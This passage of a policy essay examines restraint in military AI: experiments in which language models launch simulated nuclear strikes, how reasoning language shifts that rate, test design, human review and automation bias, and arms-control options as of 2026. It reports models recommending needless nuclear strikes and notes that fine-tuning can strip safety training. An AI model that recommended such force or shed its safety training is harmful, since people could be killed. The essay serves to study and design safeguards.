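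Fine-tuning can also remove restraint. Rivera and colleagues warn that users can undo a model's safety training fairly easily this way. An army that fine-tunes a model on its own targeting manuals might undo that training by accident, so it would have to test the model again afterwards.

Retrieval is less permanent. Software adds relevant stored documents to the prompt, as in the simulated checkpoint. Elbaum and Panter propose this too, again without a test, and the 8 percent effect of their added theory isn't encouraging. The effect of retrieval would depend heavily on the choice of documents. If Panda and Reddie are right that public doctrine exaggerates the readiness to use nuclear weapons, retrieving it could make a system more forceful. Internal guidance about limits would be a better source.

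Legal language may help against one kind of pressure. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, the study of a dispute over Greenland, found that prompts stressing international law and self-determination brought escalation back to near its baseline. But only 2,185 of its 2,572 games in English were clearly real exchanges with models. Most of the rest came from a program that produced mock results, so the finding needs to be replicated using only real model exchanges.

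Software could also require every list of options to include at least one off-ramp, so that an officer always has one to choose. The unused concessions in Payne's games suggest that a model may not recommend the off-ramp, so the display should also show what taking it would give up and what it might gain.

Adding a second model that argues for restraint might also reduce escalation, though none of the crisis experiments described so far included one. The second model would need to judge independently of the first. Hypothetically, if the first model recommended ten unneeded strikes, an independent critic might catch eight of them, while a copy of the first model might catch only two because it would have the same blind spots. League and Dawson compare running one model many times to weighing a steak repeatedly with the butcher's thumb on the scale, since every run has the same bias.

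A critic that objects to everything is also useless. Suppose 10 percent of proposed strikes are unneeded, and the critic objects to 90 percent of those and to 80 percent of the justified ones. After an objection, the chance that a strike is unneeded rises only from 10 to 11 percent, and officers would soon stop reading the objections. If the critic objected to only 10 percent of the justified strikes, the chance would rise to 50 percent, enough to justify a second look. Designers therefore have to measure how often the critic objects to justified strikes.

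### Reasoning in Japanese

Touchent found that some models launched fewer nuclear strikes when the prompt was in Japanese. To find out why, Touchent reran the scenario in which Alpha is certain to win without a strike, and explicitly told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in. The table shows how often the model launched a strike in 30 runs of each combination.

| Language of the prompt | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
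|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. The top row is the strongest evidence because both results come from the same English prompt, so a bad translation can't explain the gap.

Sonnet's reasoning also differed between the two languages. In the main experiment, 80 percent of its Japanese answers in this scenario mentioned civilians or morality unprompted, compared with 43 percent of its English ones. It launched in 1 of the 13 English runs that used moral words and in 11 of the 17 that didn't. These words may not have caused the restraint, since the model produced its reasons and its choice together.

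Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons focus more on victims. Japanese writers attach a prefix meaning "exposed to the atomic bomb" to words for people, pianos, trees and streetcars. If this focus explains the difference between the English and Japanese runs, it supports Panda and Reddie, because the model, the rules and the goal stayed the same and only the texts associated with the language changed. But the goal still mattered more when Alpha was losing. Sonnet then launched in 90 percent of Japanese runs, though Claude Opus 4.6 launched in only 43 percent, down from 90 percent in English.

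Having models reason in Japanese would be an unreliable safeguard because five of the nine models launched at high rates in every language, and officers who don't read Japanese would need a translation to check the reasoning. Switching to another language can also make a model more likely to launch. Opus never launched in English when the two sides were level, but it did in 30 percent of Portuguese runs.

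Without any instruction about reasoning, Sonnet launched a nuclear strike in 40 percent of the English runs of this scenario. Telling it to do all its analysis in English raised that to 93 percent. An engineer might add such an instruction to make the model's reasoning easier to audit, and would have no reason to expect more nuclear strikes.

### What a test of restraint should measure

A good test has to include cases where force is wrong and cases where failing to respond is wrong. Suppose researchers write scenarios for 100 false alarms and 100 real attacks that look similar at first, and experts agree beforehand on what counts as an adequate response to each attack. The results for three hypothetical systems might be as follows.

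| System | Unneeded force in 100 false alarms | No adequate response in 100 real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 |
| With a prompt that improves its judgment | 5 | 8 |
| With a prompt that makes it passive | 5 | 70 |

A test with only false alarms would rate the last two systems as equally good. Jamming that stops the attack is an adequate response and should receive full credit, just as a missile would. Otherwise, developers will learn from the test that only force is safe from criticism.

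Experts may disagree about the harder cases, and there are no records of decisions in a nuclear war to compare a model's advice with. League and Dawson suggest checking models against calculated solutions to simple games, historical crises and human players, but each comparison has gaps. Their Napoleonic games show that a model may repeat history without responding to the situation, so testers should change important facts in historical cases and see whether the model's advice changes too.

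Testers could apply Chupilkin's method of varying one fact at a time to the drone case, changing whether one radar or two had detected the object, whether the jammer worked and whether people were in shelters. The model's advice should respond to these facts but stay the same when testers reword the question, reorder the options, translate the prompt or mention that they are running a test. Both checks are necessary, because a model that always advises waiting would pass the second without responding to the facts.

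Testers should examine assigned goals and deadlines separately, since these can be good reasons to change a decision. They should run each case with and without the goal or deadline and report the difference. An instruction to win shouldn't make a model treat a harmless drone as a target, though it might reasonably change how much risk a commander accepts against a real target.

The test should also include an opponent that exploits restraint, such as one scripted to seize a small piece of territory every turn until the model responds, then stop. Another opponent could attack once by mistake, apologise and cooperate from then on. The testers would record how much territory the model lost, how forcefully it replied and whether it stopped when the opponent did. These measures would count GPT-5.2's four defeats in Payne's open-ended games as lost territory, while a score that counted only escalation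 would have made it look like the best player.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a model recommends a disastrous strike less than once in 1,000 decisions, testers would need about 3,000 decisions without such a recommendation. That is feasible for short questions, since Chupilkin collected 12,800 judgments, but much harder for long games. Companies can also change a model without notice, so a military should test a fixed version and repeat the tests after every update.

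## Human approval, delay and agreements between adversaries

Even a system that has passed thousands of tests will sometimes recommend force when it shouldn't. Armed forces usually rely on a human reviewer to stop it. Whether the reviewer can do so depends on what the software shows, how much time the reviewer has and what happens if nobody responds.

### What happens if nobody answers

Military writers describe a human as "in the loop" when software needs approval before it acts, "on the loop" when the software acts unless someone stops it, and "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* notes that these are not agreed legal categories and that actual control depends on whether an operator can step in before the attack.

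Suppose software proposes 100 strikes, 10 of them mistaken. The reviewer never makes an error but reaches only 80 percent of the proposals in time.

| If the reviewer doesn't answer | Mistaken strikes that go ahead | Justified strikes that don't |
|---|---|---|
| The system holds fire | 0 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| The system fires | 2 of 10 | 0 of 90 |

Holding fire until a reviewer decides suits a planned strike on a warehouse, which will probably still be there the next day, much better than it suits the defense of a barracks under missile attack. If a jammer or decoy is available, the software could use it while the reviewer is still deciding.

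Approval can also come too early to cover the actual target. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's account of a New York Times investigation, operators directed the drone to the station, and its software then picked the specific target, believed to be propane tanks. If so, no human approved that target. The evidence comes from recovered wreckage and from Ukrainian commanders and drone experts.

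*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes two reasons that time can run short. The weapon may impose the limit, as when a nuclear missile arrives in under 30 minutes, or commanders may create it by expecting people to keep up with software. The paper's example of the second is Israel's campaign in Gaza, as anonymous sources described it to the magazines +972 and Local Call. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by the Lavender system, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Lavender was reportedly wrong about 10 percent of the time, and that check would catch only the errors in which the person marked was a woman. Israel's military has denied using AI to identify militants and says its analysts examine each target independently. If the sources' account is accurate, commanders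 could have relieved the time pressure by ordering longer reviews.

### Why reviewers defer to the machine

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI aid. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Harder tasks and more impressive descriptions of the aid also affected how much people relied on it.

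A short training course could therefore move an officer from distrust to overconfidence. But Horowitz and Kahn measured existing knowledge rather than assigning people to a course, so the pattern may reflect other differences between the groups. Their participants were also members of the public, with no lives at stake.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested a more extreme situation, a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw images, judged whether each showed enemies or civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their judgment, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level of chance.

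Military software gives better advice than that, so deferring to it is often reasonable. Suppose the software is right 90 percent of the time, the reviewer is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the software is right about 79 percent of the time. A reviewer who always deferred would therefore make fewer mistakes than one who never did, but would correct none of the software's errors.

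Disagreement between the reviewer and the software is a useful warning. In this example, the software is wrong in about 5 percent of the cases where they agree and 21 percent of those where they disagree. An interface could ask for the reviewer's judgment before showing the recommendation, then hold fire on any disagreement until someone has looked again. Holbrook's participants also judged first but still changed their minds, so the software should record the reviewer's original answer and act on it.

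Amoroso and colleagues describe other reasons to defer to the software. A target on the screen is easy to see, while the evidence against it may take work to find, and people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. Operators who accept a bad recommendation can blame the machine, but those who wrongly override it will take the blame personally. In the Gaza account, a source also said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. A better interface can't do much to counter that incentive. Commanders would have to give reviewers credit for sound refusals as well as approvals.

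### Holding periods, second approvals and pauses

A holding period gives people time to find errors. Suppose commanders approve 100 strikes, of which 5 are mistaken, and wait a day for new imagery. The imagery exposes 3 of the mistakes, but 10 legitimate targets move away in the meantime. Commanders might accept that trade in a long campaign, but not if the 10 targets were missile launchers about to fire. If the targets were bridges, the delay would lose almost none of them because bridges can't move.

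Delay does much more harm in close defence. If a missile skimming the sea at 300 metres a second first becomes visible at 27 kilometres, it reaches the ship in 90 seconds. If the ship has time for two shots, each with a 70 percent chance of success, the missile gets through 9 percent of the time. A 30-second hold that leaves time for only one shot raises this to 30 percent.

Requiring two people to approve a strike can prevent more mistakes, but it can also block more justified strikes. Suppose each reviewer catches 60 percent of mistaken strikes and wrongly rejects 5 percent of justified ones. Two independent reviewers would catch 84 percent of the mistakes and block about 10 percent of the justified strikes. If the second reviewer just follows the first, the second review delays the decision without catching any more mistakes.

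In a flight simulation reported in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow the computer's wrong advice and to miss problems it hadn't flagged. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still missed the unflagged problems. The second reviewer should therefore work from different information, without knowing what the first decided.

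An automatic pause stops a group of machines after unexpected losses, so its threshold has to account for the losses expected by chance. If a fleet of uncrewed boats loses an average of one a day through random breakdowns, it will lose three or more in a day about once every 12 days. A pause after three losses would therefore interrupt operations needlessly more than twice a month. Five or more losses in a day would happen by chance only about once every nine months, so the cause would probably be a software fault or an attack.

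An attack is the worst time for the fleet to stop, and if Red learns that losing five boats triggers a halt, it can sink five to stop the rest. A safer rule would suspend only offensive action, so the boats could keep moving, jamming and defending people. The suspension would end after a set time unless a commander renewed it. Blue would still miss a chance to hit back early, but this matters less if it has other forces.

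### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, dismissed the alarm as a malfunction. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

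Petrov had three advantages that many reviewers of targeting software lack: he knew something about American strategy that was not in the satellite data, a separate set of sensors was due to confirm or refute the alarm within minutes, and he had one decision to make rather than hundreds. His superiors gave him no reward and reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly, a mild case of the incentive problem that Amoroso and colleagues describe.

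Nobody can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as is often claimed. He didn't control any weapons. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would have had to believe him and Soviet leaders would have had to order a launch, and any of them might have waited for radar confirmation. Most of the details come from his own recollections in interviews years later. He said then that he had thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false, so another sensible officer might have decided differently.

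His reasoning would also make a poor rule. If a warning system dismissed every attack of five missiles or fewer, an enemy could destroy the capital with five. He was right that night, and the case supports giving people a second sensor and permission to doubt the first. But it can't show how often a sceptical officer would wrongly dismiss a real attack.

Horowitz's argument that faster detection could give such an officer more time depends on how long it takes to check the alarm. Amoroso and colleagues point out that even a very accurate detector can make rare mistakes, some of a kind that no human would make, and that its reasoning may be hard to follow. If the software saves one minute but the officer needs two more minutes to check its alarm, the officer has lost a minute. But officers have to check alarms from older systems too, so the objection holds only if AI alarms take longer to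 check.

### Why a rival may not believe in restraint

These arrangements can calm Red only if Red believes they are in place, and Red cannot tell from the outside whether a drone's software includes a holding period.

Even if Blue showed Red the code, Red would have doubts, because a later update could remove the restraint. Suppose Red thinks there is a 3 percent chance each month that Blue has secretly removed it. After two years without another inspection, Red would put the chance that the restraint was still there at about 48 percent.

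In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a larger version of the problem, in which the United States tries to convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe two difficulties that also apply to weapons software. A promise may become harder to keep when circumstances change, so Red may believe in Blue's restraint during a quiet year but not just before an invasion. Governments also change, and a new defence minister may have different aims from the last one.

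Each side also fears being the only one restrained. If Blue waits for a second sensor and Red doesn't, Red may win the first exchange. This fear can stop both from adopting a rule that both would prefer. A side that can absorb a first strike has less to fear, because it can safely wait whatever the other does.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure about Blue's capabilities and intentions, as is usually the case. Restraint can help even when it isn't certain. In the first-strike model with a threshold of 0.46, Red waits if evidence lowers its estimate of the chance of attack from 0.50 to 0.45.

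### What adversaries could agree on

Declarations are the easiest remedy to adopt. A public promise can constrain a government because breaking it would damage the government's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if their own country gained. The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, and more than 50 states endorsed it, but Russia and China did not. The declaration sets useful standards among states that mostly don't expect to fight each other.

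Red would learn more from shared test results. Blue could show, for example, that its system held fire in 99 of 100 false alarms. But the results would apply to only one version of the software, and the details would help Red find the conditions under which Blue doesn't shoot. Blue could publish the types of test and the overall error rates while keeping the thresholds secret. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could detect an unannounced change by comparing a recovered copy with the fingerprint, but only after an incident, and the comparison wouldn't show whether the original program was restrained.

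An incident agreement would set rules for behaviour that both sides can see. The precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed how their ships and aircraft should signal and keep clear of each other, and later met every year to discuss violations. Horowitz and Paul Scharre have proposed a version for autonomous systems. It could require uncrewed boats to carry markings, stay a set distance from crewed ships and broadcast a signal when they are operating without a pilot. Both sides could check whether a boat came within 500 metres, for example, without inspecting any code. The agreement could also oblige the owner to report a malfunction quickly. None of the models in Payne's tournament did this after an accident.

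This is probably the most promising remedy, but Red can break the rules and call it a malfunction. A boat that broadcasts its position is also easier to sink, so both navies would probably stop complying once a war started.

A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. A hotline would work better if both sides used it for routine business and had agreed in advance on short messages such as "our system fired in error and we have stopped it". It still can't stop an exchange that ends in 30 seconds, so its purpose in that case is to prevent the next one.

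Full verification is the hardest to achieve. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* compares verifying AI with verifying the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement exists for software. Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks can't yet produce evidence that experts on all sides would accept. In addition, private companies develop most of the technology, and it may change before diplomats finish negotiating.

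Governments could instead verify physical limits. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for steps that make an attack very difficult or impossible, whatever a government later decides. Applied to weapons, this might mean that Blue keeps its armed drones at bases too far from the border for a surprise attack. Red can check that by satellite, and moving the drones forward would take hours or days, which would give Red some warning. But Blue would also be slower to defend territory near the border.

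### Policies and talks at the end of 2026

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. It was meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a looser standard than approval of every shot. Senior officials must also review some designs.

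When the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, Horowitz, who then ran the responsible office, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Lawfare describes a widespread misperception, inside and outside the Pentagon, that the directive prohibits certain kinds of weapons. According to Emmons's summary, the new version kept the same criteria for approving weapons. The directive covers weapons, so software like Maven, which only recommends targets, falls largely outside it.

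President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026, giving the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requiring a review every year after that. It is not clear from public sources whether the Pentagon has issued the update. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

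The memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to adopting AI, but it also requires systems to be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them. Another clause bars any company from being able to disable a military AI system or prevent its use. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts the dispute that preceded this clause, in which Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A supplier could hardly keep the power to stop a strike under this rule, so restraint in American systems will depend on what the government requires.

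Other American documents point toward less human control. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine. The doctrine foresees systems in which AI starts an action and humans monitor it, and suggests that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which can be true alongside the doctrine's statements because its chapter is about the future.

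The Pentagon is also building an Autonomous Warfare Command around such weapons. It plans for the command to begin operating by October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Governments have gone furthest in committing to human control over nuclear weapons. At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France and China) have publicly made such commitments, but the wording varies. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision itself. That narrower wording would allow a president to rely on a warning that software produced and no human checked.

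Part of the American commitment has since become less clear. NSPM-11 rescinded a 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, apparently including a framework that forbade agencies from using AI to remove humans from critical steps in a president's nuclear decisions. The public text of the new memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex. A statement of policy that Congress passed in December 2024 still calls for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

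In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, which Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. An "AI incident" could mean either a civilian model out of control or a drone that fired on a ship. The channel will help in a military crisis only if both governments agree that it covers weapons and if the people who answer can reach commanders quickly.

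The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts unanimously adopted its final report, according to a UN transcript. The report set out elements of a possible agreement but did not settle whether that agreement would be binding. A draft from earlier in the year called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", ThePrint reported. The ICRC considered the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

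The conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November did not go that far. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts have two years to develop an instrument and advise on whether it should be binding. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A month earlier, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country can block a decision.

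Some observers therefore want to move the talks elsewhere. States that want a treaty could then write a stricter one, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. The current talks do not cover decision-support systems. Amoroso and colleagues want binding rules for those too, because a reviewer who has only 20 seconds may have very little control over the decision.

### The case for speed and automated threats

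Opponents of these limits argue that a slower force loses. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the new command, he said war is changing faster than "the process to support it", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A government will also find it harder to deter an attack if it expects its drones to lose close fights because they wait for approval.

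The argument against requiring human approval for each target is strongest when Red can jam Blue's communications. A drone that needs approval can't attack once its link is blocked, so Red could defeat a whole fleet of such drones without shooting at any of them. Blue could instead authorise its drones in advance to attack tanks, but not people, inside a marked area for the next 20 minutes. A human would still decide where the drones can attack and what kind of target they can hit, but wouldn't approve each target. The software will still make some mistakes that a person would have caught.

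Elsewhere, approval adds less delay than the argument implies. If it takes 30 minutes to find a target, check it and move a weapon into range, a two-minute review is less than 7 percent of the total. Removing the review would save little time in a planned campaign but would matter a great deal to a ship with 90 seconds to defend itself.

Another objection is that a country that promises to keep humans in control gives up a useful nuclear threat. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be disastrous for the side that made it. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes such threats more convincing, using survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. In a scenario where Russia invades Estonia, they found that tying a threat to an automated launch system could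 make it more credible and make people more willing to back down.

The finding is worrying, but it is weak support for automation. The respondents read about an imaginary crisis, and leaders in a real one might try to destroy the automated system before it could fire. In the scenario, automation also helped the invader, which gives other states a reason to want a ban on such systems. Schwartz and Horowitz present the finding as a warning about governments that might adopt these systems.

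Automation also makes a threat more believable by making an unwanted launch more likely. Suppose it raises from 60 to 70 percent the chance that a rival backs down, but adds a 2 percent chance of launching by mistake during the crisis. The trade is worthwhile only if an accidental nuclear war would be less than five times as bad as a failed threat. Few governments would believe that, and the trade gets worse if the rival automates too, because then neither side can back down after a false alarm.
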